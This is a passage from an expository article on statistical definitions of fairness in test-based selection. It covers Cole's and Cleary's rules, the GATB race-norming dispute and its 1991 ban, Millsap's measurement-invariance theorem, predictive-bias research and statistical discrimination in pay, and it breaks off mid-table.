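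Because the groups share a regression line, Cleary's rule uses one cut-off for both. A cut-off of 0.71 selects 4.5% of the minority and 23.9% of the majority, which fills the 100 places. An applicant exactly at the cut-off has a 66% chance of success in either group, so Einhorn and Bass's rule gives the same result.

Among applicants who would succeed, about 10% of the minority group get in (about 3 of 31), compared with about 37% of the majority group (73 of 200).

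To apply Cole's rule, we lower the minority's cut-off and raise the majority's, always filling 100 places, until applicants who would succeed have the same chance of admission in both groups. Cole found the answer by trial and error with printed tables of the normal distribution. The cut-offs are −0.02 for the minority and 0.81 for the majority. The college then admits 16.4% of the minority and 20.9% of the majority. Those admitted include 10 of the 31 minority applicants who would succeed and 65 of the 200 majority applicants who would, a 32% chance in both groups.

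The next table adds Thorndike's rule and Darlington's rule with a bonus of 0.5. Each cell gives the minority's figure first, then the majority's. The last two columns follow from Cole's assumptions about the pool.

| Rule | Cut-offs | Share admitted | Would-be successes admitted | Success rate of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary; Einhorn and Bass | 0.71 / 0.71 | 4.5% / 23.9% | 10% / 37% | 74% / 76% |
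| Thorndike | 0.11 / 0.78 | 13.3% / 21.6% | 27% / 34% | 63% / 77% |
| Cole | −0.02 / 0.81 | 16.4% / 20.9% | 32% / 32% | 61% / 78% |
| Darlington, bonus of 0.5 | −0.16 / 0.84 | 20% / 20% | 38% / 31% | 59% / 78% |

Moving from Cleary's rule to Cole's slightly lowers the number of the college's 100 students who succeed, from 76 to about 75. The change replaces 12 majority students, of whom 8 would have succeeded, with 12 minority students, of whom about 7 succeed.

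Under Cole's rule, the college admits a minority applicant with a 50% chance of success, while a majority applicant with a 67% chance loses their place. The majority applicant can object that the college knew of nothing in the other's favour except group membership. Cole answers that under the single cut-off, minority applicants who would have succeeded were less than a third as likely to be admitted as majority applicants who would have succeeded.

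All the rules except Darlington's agree in Case A, where the groups would succeed equally often and the test is equally accurate for both, but minority scores are one point lower. These rules select 20% of each group by setting a lower cut-off for the minority. A common line would predict too low for the minority here, as many critics of testing feared. Cole notes that studies of college admissions very rarely found this. They usually found something closer to Case B, or a common line that predicted minority grades too high.

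Cole's rule can also reduce the overall success rate by more than it does in Case B. In Case C, the groups have the same average scores and outcomes, but the test predicts poorly for the minority. Cole's rule then selects a larger share of the minority than of the majority, and the overall success rate is 81%, compared with 88% under Einhorn and Bass's rule.

### Mirror images and expected utility

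In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In its lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick objected that several of the criteria contradict themselves. A rule about who is selected can also be written as a rule about who is rejected, and if fairness requires the first, it seems to require the second. But the two often lead to different cut-offs.

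Thorndike's rule shows the problem in Case B. If selections should be proportional to successes, then rejections should presumably be proportional to failures. The failure rate is 50% in the majority and 69.15% in the minority, so to reject 400 people in that proportion, the college would have to reject about 74% of the majority and 103% of the minority, which is impossible. Even a partial move towards this target would mean admitting fewer minority applicants, whereas Thorndike's original rule means admitting more.

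In 1973 Robert Linn described, without endorsing, a criterion that requires equal success rates among those selected from each group. It has a similar problem. If a college meets it in Case B, about 42% of the majority applicants it rejects would have succeeded, compared with about 29% of the minority applicants it rejects, so judged by its rejections the college is harder on the majority. Cole's rule can also be reversed, to require that applicants who would fail have the same chance of rejection in each group. The two versions agree closely in Case B, where about 91% of would-be failures are rejected in each group, but in general they don't.

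Einhorn and Bass's rule avoids this difficulty because a 66% chance of success is the same as a 34% chance of failure, so either description gives the same cut-off.

The objection is weaker against Cole than against Thorndike. Someone who would succeed has a plausible claim to a fair chance of a place, but it is hard to see why someone who would fail has a claim to a fair chance of rejection. An institution can consistently care about the first and not the second, but it has to defend that choice on moral grounds, because there is no statistical reason to prefer one version over the other.

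Petersen and Novick concluded that institutions should state their values as numbers and maximize expected utility. Petersen (1976) worked out the mathematics of one such method in *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*. The institution assigns a value to each possible result, such as selecting someone who succeeds or selecting someone who fails, and weights each value by the probability of that result.

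For example, suppose a college values a majority student's success at 1, anyone's failure at −2, and a rejection at 0. It should admit a majority applicant if their chance of success, p, is greater than 2 × (1 − p), which means above two-thirds. If it values a minority student's success at 2, the threshold for minority applicants is one-half. These thresholds are close to the chances of success at Cole's two cut-offs in Case B, 50% and 68%, so Cole's rule leads to roughly the same decisions there as valuing a minority success twice as much as a majority one.

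Putting it this way makes the trade-off explicit but leaves open who should choose the values. It also departs from Cole's argument, which was about what the college owes to able applicants. Someone can accept that argument without thinking that one group's successes are worth more than another's.

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately after the 1976 issue. They quote Cole's own 2001 conclusion: "There were no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness."

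### Scoring the General Aptitude Test Battery by race

The researchers had not agreed, but officials still had to choose a rule. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supplied state employment offices with the General Aptitude Test Battery, or GATB, which tested mental, perceptual and motor skills. The offices used it to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. By 1980, as Gottfredson recounts in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, the Service had concluded that the GATB could usefully predict performance in almost every job. But Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. A 1971 Supreme Court ruling required employers whose tests produced racial differences in hiring to prove that the tests were relevant to the job, so the Service feared that few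 employers would use the GATB.

It therefore began to rank applicants only against members of their own group, a practice that critics called race-norming. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Offices then referred people in order of percentile, so they referred roughly equal shares of each group. About 30 state agencies used the test for some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

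Offices did not tell applicants about the conversion. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a hostile account, describes a white applicant, Larry Holman, who took the test in Virginia in December 1989. According to the handout for applicants, a score of 50 meant they had done better than 49% of people nationwide who had taken the test. In fact, the score compared Holman, like everyone else, only with his own group. Employers received a general explanation of the method but were not told whether a particular score had been adjusted.

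In 1986 the Justice Department objected that the practice was illegal and unconstitutional. According to the National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, the department held that racial preferences were allowed only as a last resort, to remedy serious discrimination by the particular employer. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law replied that courts had already approved several kinds of score adjustment, including 250 extra points for minority candidates on a New York promotion exam that had underpredicted their performance. The two departments agreed not to expand the programme further until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had studied it.

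### The committee's defence of adjustment

The committee published its findings in the National Research Council's *Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), edited by John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor. It estimated that GATB scores correlated at only about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. At that correlation, a person at the 84th percentile of the test would have a 62% chance of being an above-average worker, and a person at the 16th percentile would still have a 38% chance.

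The National Academies chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* explains the two ideas of fairness using a study of 136 working carpenters. The committee set arbitrary cut-offs to divide the carpenters into those who would pass or fail the test, and into those whose supervisors' ratings counted as good or poor.

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, good at the job | 11 | 60 | 71 |
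| White, poor at the job | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Black, good at the job | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Black, poor at the job | 24 | 5 | 29 |

The test favours Black carpenters if we compare people with the same test result, reading down the columns. Among those who passed, 38% of Black carpenters and 13% of white carpenters were poor at the job. Among those who failed, 25% of Black carpenters and 50% of white carpenters were good at it. But the test favours white carpenters if we compare people with the same job performance, reading across the rows. Half of the good Black carpenters failed, but only 15% of the good white ones did. Only 17% of the poor Black carpenters passed, compared with 45% of the poor white ones.

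Richard Seymour of the Lawyers' Committee confused the two readings. He analysed data on 47 jobs and found, as in the carpenters' rows, that the test would have screened out many more of the successful Black workers, so he concluded that it underpredicts Black workers' performance. The GATB committee answered that underprediction concerns people with the same score, and that among them the test, if anything, slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance. Seymour's figures supported a valid complaint about able workers' chances of selection, but not his claim of underprediction.

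The committee also stressed that racial bias in the test didn't cause the pattern in the rows. An imperfect test wrongly rejects many able people among low scorers of every race, and a group with a lower average score has proportionally more low scorers. The committee still judged the result unfair, because in its view groups that have long suffered discrimination, and still do, should not also bear most of the cost of an imperfect test. This is a moral premise, and the committee acknowledged that psychometrics alone could not settle the question.

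The committee also argued that adjustment loses little of the test's benefit. It considered a test whose correlation with performance is 0.2 in each group, with minority scores averaging 0.9 standard deviations lower. If offices refer people in order of raw score until they have referred 20% of the majority, they refer only 4% of the minority. Ranking within groups raises this to 20%, while the correlation between score and performance across all applicants falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The gain in performance from using the test is proportional to that correlation, so adjustment loses about a tenth of the gain. If the test overpredicts minority performance, as some of the evidence suggested, the loss is about a fifth. The committee admitted that the loss could matter to an employer with 10 or 20 suitable candidates for every job.

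Ranking within groups removes the whole difference in average scores, which is more than fairness given the outcome requires. The committee therefore described a second method, which adds a smaller amount to each minority score:

adjustment = (1 − r²) × difference in average scores

Suppose the correlation r between the test and job performance is 0.3, the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, and one regression line fits both groups. Average performance then differs by 0.3 standard deviations, which accounts for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations of the difference in test scores. The remaining 0.91 is the average score gap between members of the two groups who perform equally well. Adding it to minority scores makes the test unbiased between groups given actual job performance. For a perfect test, the adjustment would be zero. At the GATB's level of accuracy, this adjustment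 and ranking within groups gave almost identical results, and the committee slightly preferred the ranking because it was simpler.

The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* advised the Service to keep adjusting scores when choosing whom to refer, but to be open about it. It recommended giving employers and applicants both a percentile within the named group and the chance of above-average performance calculated from the unadjusted score. The committee also suggested that offices could refer everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking. In its example, an employer with two openings asks to see four people and is sent six. The committee presented this as a way to achieve both kinds of fairness. Nobody loses a referral under this approach, but the employer still has only two jobs to fill and must decide which ranking to follow.

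### The critics and the ban

Gottfredson, one of the committee's main critics, argued that it had presented a political preference as a scientific finding. In its summary, the committee claimed "scientific grounds" for adjusting scores, but its data supported complaints in both directions, and it gave no technical reason to read the rows instead of the columns. Gottfredson is right on this point. The committee chose the rows because of its view of what society owes to disadvantaged groups, and calling the recommendation a moral one throughout would have been clearer.

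In Gottfredson's carpenter simulation, adjusting the test so that fewer good Black carpenters fail also lets more poor ones pass. If the number of good Black carpenters who fail drops from 8 to 2, so that they pass about as often as good white carpenters, the number of poor Black carpenters who pass rises from 5 to 17. The test then classifies 58% of Black carpenters correctly instead of 71%, and 55% of those who pass are poor at the job, compared with 13% of white carpenters who pass. Among poor carpenters, the test passed 17% of Black and 45% of white carpenters before the adjustment, but afterwards it passes 59% of the Black carpenters. The adjusted test therefore roughly satisfies Cole's rule, which requires equal pass rates among good workers, but still violates its mirror image, which requires equal pass rates among poor workers.

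But the carpenters are an extreme example. Supervisors rated 78% of the white carpenters good but only 36% of the Black ones, a much larger difference than the committee assumed for a typical job. With the committee's correlation of 0.2 and a test gap of 0.9, average performance differs by only 0.18 standard deviations. If an office refers the top 20% of each group, about 61% of the referred majority workers and 54% of the referred minority workers will perform above the majority's average. In Cole's Case B, where the correlation is 0.5, selecting 20% of each group gave success rates of 78% and 59%.

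The loss from adjustment therefore depends heavily on how well the test predicts, which the critics also disputed. Gottfredson argued that the committee had assumed supervisors' ratings to be more reliable than they are and had failed to correct for the narrower range of scores among people who already have jobs. Both choices make a test look less accurate than it is. If the test were more accurate, the committee's formula would call for a smaller adjustment, and ranking within groups would exceed it by more.

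Another objection was that dividing workers into good and poor ignores differences in performance within each category. If one group performs better on average, its good workers also tend to be better than the other group's good workers, so giving both groups' good workers the same chance of selection treats unequal performance as equal. This criticism is valid for Cole's rule and the carpenters' percentages, but not for the committee's formula, which compares people at exactly the same level of performance. In Case B that formula would give a difference of 0.75 between the cut-offs, compared with 0.83 under Cole's rule, so dividing workers into good and poor accounts for only about a tenth of the adjustment under Cole's rule.

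Critics also pointed out that the adjustment does not help the people whose wrongful rejection justified it. Able workers whom the test wrongly rejects have low scores, but offices refer applicants from the top score down, so minority applicants with fairly high scores benefit most. No method based on the test alone can avoid this, because the test can't distinguish able low scorers from other low scorers. The adjustment equalizes the share of able people selected from each group, but able workers who remain below the cut-off gain nothing.

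By 1991 the practice had become a public controversy. The Los Angeles Times' *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* reported that even the chairman of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission called it "condescending and inequitable". Congress had included the committee's idea of fairness in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. Gottfredson writes that when this became known, the sponsors of the next bill, who were already trying to show that it did not impose quotas, agreed to ban the practice.

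The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it unlawful for employers and referral agencies to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In hiring, that rules out Cole's separate cut-offs, Darlington's bonus and ranking within groups. It also rules out the separate regression lines that Cleary's definition requires when a common line underpredicts one group's performance. The law requires employers to treat equal scores equally, even if those scores predict different performance for different groups, so it doesn't adopt any of the researchers' definitions.

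The Labor Department had already suspended race-norming. It still considered the GATB valid, but said that offices should not base referrals on it alone, and announced a $6 million study of how to improve the test.

Employers still had to justify tests that produced racial differences in hiring, so psychologists looked for other ways to reduce the differences. One was banding, which treats scores as equal unless they differ by more than measurement error could plausibly explain. Employers can then choose freely among applicants within a band, and some proposals gave preference to minority applicants at that stage. Gottfredson considered banding another political choice presented as a technical one. On the Wonderlic, a widely used job test, a band based on the usual 95% standard would be 0.96 standard deviations wide, almost the same as the average difference between Black and white applicants.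 An applicant at the 50th percentile could then count as equal to one at about the 83rd.

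## A test that measures everyone alike and predicts differently

The GATB committee and its critics both judged the test against supervisors' ratings of how people later did the job. Psychometricians, who study the theory of mental testing, have another standard that leaves later performance out. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group:

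P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

This is separation, with a person's exact ability as the true outcome. Ability is a latent variable, which researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from the pattern of people's answers.

When groups differ in average ability, a test with this property generally cannot also meet Cleary's standard, under which people with equal scores perform equally well later on. The psychometrician Roger Millsap proved this in the 1990s. Many psychologists had assumed that a test with the property would also meet the standard.

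### Millsap's theorem

Millsap used a model in which one ability affects both the test score and later performance. Olivera Aguilar (2010), in *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors*, a thesis that Millsap supervised, sets it out. In simplified notation:

score = a + b × ability + error

performance = c + d × ability + error

Measurement invariance requires a, b, c, d and the variance of each error to be the same in both groups, so only the distribution of ability can differ. Millsap showed that the lines predicting performance from score can then have the same slope only if ability has the same variance in both groups. Even when the slopes match, the line is higher for the group with the higher average ability.

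The cause is regression to the mean, as in Kelley's formula. When ability varies equally in both groups, the distance between the lines is:

gap in performance at equal scores = d × (1 − reliability) × difference in average ability

In the earlier example of groups A and B, average abilities are 10 points apart and the test's reliability is one half. If performance, like the score, equals ability plus random error, then d is 1 and the gap is 5 points. Members of A who score 100 perform at 100 on average, while members of B with the same score perform at 95. The gap disappears only if the test is perfect, the groups have equal average ability, or ability has no effect on performance.

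If we compare people who perform equally instead, those who perform at 100 have average test scores of 100 in A and 95 in B. The test therefore seems to favour B among equal scorers and A among equal performers, although it treats people of equal ability alike. Under Millsap's model, the group with the higher averages must perform better on average among equal scorers and score higher on average among equal performers, so researchers can partly check the model. Both results held in Millsap's data on 12,424 examinees. In data on 68,766 others, one group had the higher average in one comparison and the lower average in the other, so the model could not be right.

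Passing such a check doesn't prove that a test is unbiased. Olivera Aguilar simulated a test that gave one group higher scores than the other at equal ability, then fitted Millsap's model to the results. With one test and one measure of performance, the usual test of fit rejected the model in only about 5% of samples, no more often than when there was no bias, even at a sample size of 20,000. The bias instead produced negative estimates of the test's error variance, although a variance cannot be negative. Millsap and Meredith had already concluded in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* (1992) that studies relying only on observed measures generally cannot establish whether a test has measurement bias.

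### Passing Cleary's standard with biased questions

In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) use a corollary of the theorem to argue against Cleary's standard. If the groups differ in average ability but not in spread, a test designer can make an unbiased test meet that standard by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group.

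Suppose the extra questions lower every score in B by 10 points and leave A's scores unchanged. Members of B who now score 100 would have scored 110 before, so their average ability is 45 + 55 = 100. Members of A who score 100 also have an average ability of 100, so one line now fits both groups. But members of B whose ability is 100 now score 90 on average, while equally able members of A still score 100.

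An employer who used this test with a single cut-off of 100 would select the same people as one who kept the original test and required 100 from A and 110 from B. The second employer openly sets a higher bar for B, while the first appears to treat everyone the same.

A smaller bias can go unnoticed in the same way. If the extra questions lowered B's scores by only 4 points, the test would still overpredict B's performance by 3 points and so appear to favour B. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) make this point in their title, *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*.

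In *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, Borsboom (2006) complained that psychologists had ignored all this. Two years after Millsap's 1997 paper, the American testing profession's official standards still described a test as unbiased, under one broadly accepted definition, if the groups' regression lines were indistinguishable. In 2000, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt called the issue of test bias "scientifically dead", citing the similarity of those lines. Borsboom replied that if groups differ in ability, identical lines are a reason to suspect the test.

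### Equal treatment at every level, unequal error rates

Measurement invariance also conflicts with equal error rates. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with two groups, L and H, in which every candidate has an ability above zero and is therefore suitable for selection. In L, 80% of candidates have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2. In H, the shares are reversed. Scores equal ability plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and an institution rejects anyone who scores below zero. In both groups, it rejects about 16% of candidates with an ability of 1 and 2% of those with an ability of 2.

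| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people from L | 128 of 800 rejected | 4 of 200 rejected | 132 (13%) |
| 1,000 people from H | 32 of 200 rejected | 16 of 800 rejected | 48 (5%) |

A suitable person from L is more than twice as likely to be rejected as one from H, even though two people with the same ability always face the same risk. The difference is entirely because a larger share of L's suitable candidates are close to the line. Police search data can show the same effect.

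Borsboom and colleagues describe this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined. Suppose a police department hires 80% of applicants and a fire department hires 30%, regardless of sex. If 40 women and 10 men apply to the police department, and 10 women and 40 men apply to the fire department, then 35 women and 20 men get jobs. The departments in this example correspond to the levels of ability.

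For normally distributed abilities with equal spread, they prove that a measurement-invariant test with a single cut-off always rejects a smaller share of suitable members, and accepts a larger share of unsuitable members, in the group with the higher average. The able and less able members of A and B in the first table of this reference show this pattern. If the spreads also differ, the error rates or predictive values may differ in other directions, but they cannot all be equal between the groups.

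"Holding the truth fixed" can therefore give different answers about the same test, depending on how finely we measure the truth. Error rates alone, whether equal or unequal between groups, don't show whether a test treats equally able candidates alike. For example, the institution could reduce wrongful rejections in L to 5% by lowering L's cut-off to about −0.55, but candidates with an ability of 1 would then have a 6% risk of rejection in L and a 16% risk in H.

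The coarse comparison still describes a real burden. If a job requires only being above the line, all 132 rejected candidates from L could have done it, and being near the line does not make up for their rejection. But, as with the GATB committee's carpenters, the cause is an imprecise test rather than a biased one.

Borsboom and colleagues simulated tests of varying reliability for groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. The share of suitable people who were accepted differed between the groups by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the share of accepted people who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when reliability was low.

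One suggestion is to give everyone who scores near the cut-off extra questions of about that difficulty. Most wrong decisions occur there, so this would narrow the gaps in error rates between groups while still treating people of equal ability alike. Giving a longer test only to the lower-scoring group would narrow the gap in wrongful rejections but widen the gap in wrongful acceptances.

### Overprediction

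If ability tests were unbiased and groups differed in average ability, Millsap's theorem would lead us to expect the tests to overpredict the later performance of lower-scoring groups. Researchers have reported this pattern for decades. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2010) challenges the consensus that the groups' regression lines have the same slope and that, where they differ in height, the minority's line is lower. Studies have reported lower lines for Black and Hispanic Americans, minorities in the Netherlands and Israel, and Black South Africans.

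The theorem can explain more of the overprediction when the test is less reliable. Suppose that the groups' average abilities differ by one standard deviation of test scores, and that a difference of this size raises college grades by half a standard deviation. The formula above then gives an average grade difference between equal scorers from the two groups of 0.05 standard deviations if the reliability is 0.9, and 0.15 if it is 0.7. Borsboom and colleagues note that the SAT's reliability is often above 0.9 in the general population but may be much lower among applicants to a single college, who have already selected themselves by ability.

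*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect using SAT scores and first-year grades from 176 colleges. Black students' grades were on average 0.19 grade points below those of white students with the same test scores and high-school grades. Correcting for measurement error in the SAT reduced this gap only to 0.17, and the gap for Hispanic students from 0.10 to 0.09. About a quarter of the statistically significant gaps at individual colleges were no longer significant after the correction, but the corrected estimates also varied more, which makes significance harder to reach.

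On these figures, measurement error in the SAT explains only about a tenth of the average overprediction. The rest must come from something else that affects grades, or from how colleges award them. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023), in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, list opportunity to learn, academic advice and course difficulty among the possible influences. Measurement error also cannot explain why tests underpredict women's college grades relative to men's, unless women average higher on whatever the test measures.

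Culpepper and colleagues also found signs of measurement bias in the SAT's mathematics section. Among students with equal general ability, as estimated from all three SAT sections, Black students scored about a third of a standard deviation lower in mathematics than white students. The difference was statistically significant in three-quarters of the comparisons. This estimate assumes that the reading section is unbiased and that one ability underlies all three sections. A separate difference in mathematical skill could produce the same result. If the bias is real, it should reduce overprediction, by the same arithmetic as the biased questions above, so overprediction may be larger without it.

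### The dispute over the standard check

The usual check for predictive bias fits one regression line to everybody, then tests whether letting the groups' lines differ in height or slope improves the predictions by more than chance would. Aguinis and colleagues argued from billions of simulated samples that this check is itself biased, because it tends to miss real differences in slope and to find differences in height that favour minorities when none exist.

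Their argument about slopes concerns statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Reviews of studies of hiring tests had found typical samples of only about 70 to 110 people. Even a study of the GATB with 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers had, by their calculation, a power of only 10%. The same study's comparison of the white workers with a larger minority sample of 6,296 had a power of 5.1%.

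These two figures are less damning than they look, because Aguinis and colleagues calculated the power to detect differences of the size the study had observed. In the second comparison, test scores correlated with performance at 0.15 in one group and 0.14 in the other. Almost any study would miss a difference that small, and few employers would care about it. The argument is much stronger when applied to the typical small study, which could miss a difference large enough to matter.

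The difference in height between the lines, which they call an artefact, comes partly from the mechanism in Millsap's theorem. An unreliable test separates the lines even if people of equal true ability perform equally well. That is a good reason not to blame the test's questions. But colleges admit people on their actual scores, and students from the lower-scoring group will still get lower grades than a common line predicts.

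The replies used real records. *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions* (Mattern and Patterson, 2013) used College Board data for more than 475,000 students and again found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research* (Berry and Zhao, 2015) also found overprediction of African Americans' job performance.

The evidence on Hispanic workers is less settled. Berry and colleagues (2020) estimated that ability tests underpredict their job performance by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2023) instead found overprediction of 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, using 119 studies that each reported everything needed for the calculation. The size depended on the corrections for statistical artefacts, which researchers still dispute.

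Aguinis and Culpepper have since reanalysed the College Board data. In all 511 comparisons between white students and Black or Hispanic students, the best-fitting model let the lines differ in both height and slope. This is evidence against the old consensus that slopes are equal, but a better fit doesn't show how large the differences are or whom they favour.

### Measurement or prediction

Borsboom and colleagues give three reasons for defining test bias by measurement invariance. First, under Cleary's standard, an intelligence test can count as unbiased even if equally intelligent people from different ethnic groups have different expected scores. Second, the verdict depends on which later outcome researchers choose and when they measure it, so a test might be unbiased for first-year grades but biased for graduation. Third, reversing the regression can reverse the verdict, as it did with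 A and B, whereas a measurement model fixes the direction by treating scores as effects of ability.

The best case for prediction starts from the test's purpose. Michael Kane, replying to Borsboom, called equal prediction "a major issue in itself" when institutions use tests to decide who gets a job or a college place. A tape measure has measurement invariance, but it wouldn't help an employer choose accountants. Kane also pointed out that a latent scale takes most of its meaning from the tasks its designers chose to include. An institution can check its predictions against its own records, but checking measurement invariance requires a model and assumptions about which questions are unbiased.

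Underprediction can keep out applicants who would have done well, and overprediction can admit students who then fail. Schmidt and Hunter argued in 1974 that anyone who believes in treating individuals on merit should regard both as unfair.

Cleary's standard is therefore a poor way to detect biased questions, because biased questions can help a test meet it. It is better suited to judging whether an institution can interpret a given score the same way for everyone. If the institution can't, it still has to decide whether to take group membership into account. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, would allow this when a test serves as a measurement, as in medical diagnosis, but not when it serves as a contest. If two applicants have the same score, he argues, it is wrong to prefer one because their mother had more education.

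Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that this choice could also encourage prejudice. If the lower-scoring group really does have lower average ability, more of its successful applicants will turn out to be unsuitable, and other people may hold those failures against the whole group.

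## Pay and hiring: the same records read in two directions

If one group performs worse than another at the same test score, an employer can avoid overpredicting that group's performance by interpreting the scores differently for each group. In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described how employers who did this would set pay. Economists call the practice statistical discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn, 2022) contrasts it with taste-based discrimination, which comes from hostility to a group rather than from valid statistical inference.

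### Pay equal to expected productivity

*Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) sets out Phelps's model in a simple form. An employer can't observe a worker's productivity directly, but sees a noisy test score and knows the true average productivity of the worker's group. Competition between employers pushes pay towards the best estimate of the worker's productivity, which Kelley's formula gives.

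In the first example, groups A and B have average abilities of 100 and 90, and the formula puts half the weight on the group's average and half on the individual's score. If each point of ability is worth a dollar a day to the employer, a member of A who scores 90 earns 50 + 45 = $95 a day, and a member of B who scores 100 earns 45 + 50 = $95. Workers of both kinds also produce $95 a day on average. At every other level of pay, too, members of each group produce on average what they are paid, so the employer's estimates are unbiased given the prediction, and neither group is a better bargain.

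As before, the formula leaves a gap between people of equal ability. Workers who actually produce $100 a day earn an average of $100 in A and $95 in B, and the gap is $5 at every other level of productivity too. Yet each group's average pay equals its average output, $100 in A and $90 in B, because the employer overpays the below-average workers within each group and underpays the above-average ones by the same total amount.

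### Whether this is economic discrimination

Economists usually define labour-market discrimination as unequal pay for equal productivity, which the $5 gap seems to fit. Aigner and Cain instead define discrimination against a group as average pay out of proportion to average productivity, and by that definition the gap is not discrimination. They argue that employers with imperfect information will inevitably pay some equally productive people differently. This happens even within a single group, because some people are luckier on the test than others, and nobody regards that as race or sex discrimination.

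They add that paying workers with equal scores the same would discriminate against A, whose members produce more at each score. They agree that if B's average is lower because its members had worse schooling or training, this is discrimination, but they say it happened before those members entered the labour market. In their view, an employer who takes the lower average into account discriminates no more than one who pays less to workers with less experience.

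The economists Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius disagreed, writing that it is discrimination to treat each member of a group as if they had its average characteristics, even when the employer is right about the average. Aigner and Cain replied to a similar definition by asking whether a test score is a person's "own" characteristic, since an employer who relies on it is also judging that person by the average of a group, everyone with the same score.

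That is a good answer to anyone who objects to generalizing as such, but productive members of B still have a complaint. Among equally productive workers, luck on the test favours and harms members of A and B to the same extent, whereas the $5 always comes out of the pay of members of B. A member of B who produces $100 a day also receives none of the money that the employer overpays to less productive members. Aigner and Cain call the inequality "profoundly disturbing", but take some comfort that it should shrink as employers learn more about their workers.

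The employer's accuracy can also depend on its own behaviour. Patty and Penn describe a second family of models, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which the groups start out identical and come to differ only because of what people believe about each other. If employers expect little of one group, its members may have less reason to acquire skills, and the low expectation comes true. Pay could then match productivity at every level of the estimate even though employers' beliefs had caused the difference in productivity between the groups.

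### When employers know less about one group

Equally able workers from different groups can be paid differently even if the groups' average productivity is the same. Phelps assumed that ability varied more among Black workers, which would make a test more reliable for them. Aigner and Cain found this implausible and pointed to evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students. The two groups' average pay is still equal, but pay in the group with the less reliable test stays closer to that average, so its ablest workers earn less than equally able workers in the other group and its least able earn more.

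That balance disappears if employers hire only from the top. Suppose A and B both have an average productivity of $100 a day, but the test's reliability is 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. About 16% of each group can produce at least $110. If an employer hires only people whose estimated productivity is at least $110, it hires about 79 of every 1,000 applicants from A and fewer than 1 of every 1,000 from B. Aigner and Cain do count this as economic discrimination in the outcome, even though the employer has no racial preference and hires only on expected productivity.

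They also considered employers who dislike risk and so pay less for a worker whose productivity is uncertain. This would lower B's average pay, but they doubted it could explain racial pay gaps of 10 to 30% among workers with equal schooling. Large firms can absorb a few bad hires, employers who worry less about risk would bid up the wages of underpaid workers, and a large pay penalty would make it profitable to develop a better test.

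In *Bayesian Injustice*, the philosophers Kevin Dorst and Bernhard Salow use two buckets of ten coins to explain the underlying problem. Each coin has either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads, and the buckets have the same expected mix. You may flip each coin in the first bucket once and each coin in the second twice, then must bet on one coin to land heads. A coin that lands heads on its only flip has a 67% chance of being the type that favors heads, while one that lands heads on both flips has an 80% chance. You should therefore bet on a coin that landed heads twice, which can only come from the second bucket.

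Good coins in the first bucket lose out only because nobody flipped them again. Dorst and Salow compare this to graduate admissions in which applicants from prestigious universities do better even if they are no more able and the department has no prejudice in their favour. The cause is "differential legibility", meaning that the department can learn more about some applicants than about others. They conclude that the resulting unfairness is either purely structural or a fault in how people inquire. On the second view, a department could choose rationally among its applicants and still be at fault for not finding out more about some of them.

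Being easier to assess helps a group when places are scarce and harms it when only the worst candidates are rejected. In the coin example, if you had to throw away one coin instead of betting on one, you would choose a coin with two tails, which also comes from the second bucket.

### Direct and reverse regression

In the salary lawsuits of the 1970s and 1980s, the parties had to infer discrimination from an employer's records. The usual method was direct regression, which estimates how much pay differs between men and women with the same recorded qualifications. Some statisticians proposed reverse regression, which estimates how much qualifications differ between men and women with the same pay. Under this approach, a firm discriminates against women if its female employees are more qualified than equally paid men.

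The two methods might seem bound to agree, since if women earn less than equally qualified men, equally paid women should be more qualified. But this follows only if qualifications and sex determine pay exactly. Here is an invented firm with 100 men and 100 women, in which half the staff have four years of training and the rest have none:

| | Paid $60,000 | Paid $40,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
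| Men, four years of training | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Men, no training | 15 | 25 | 40 |
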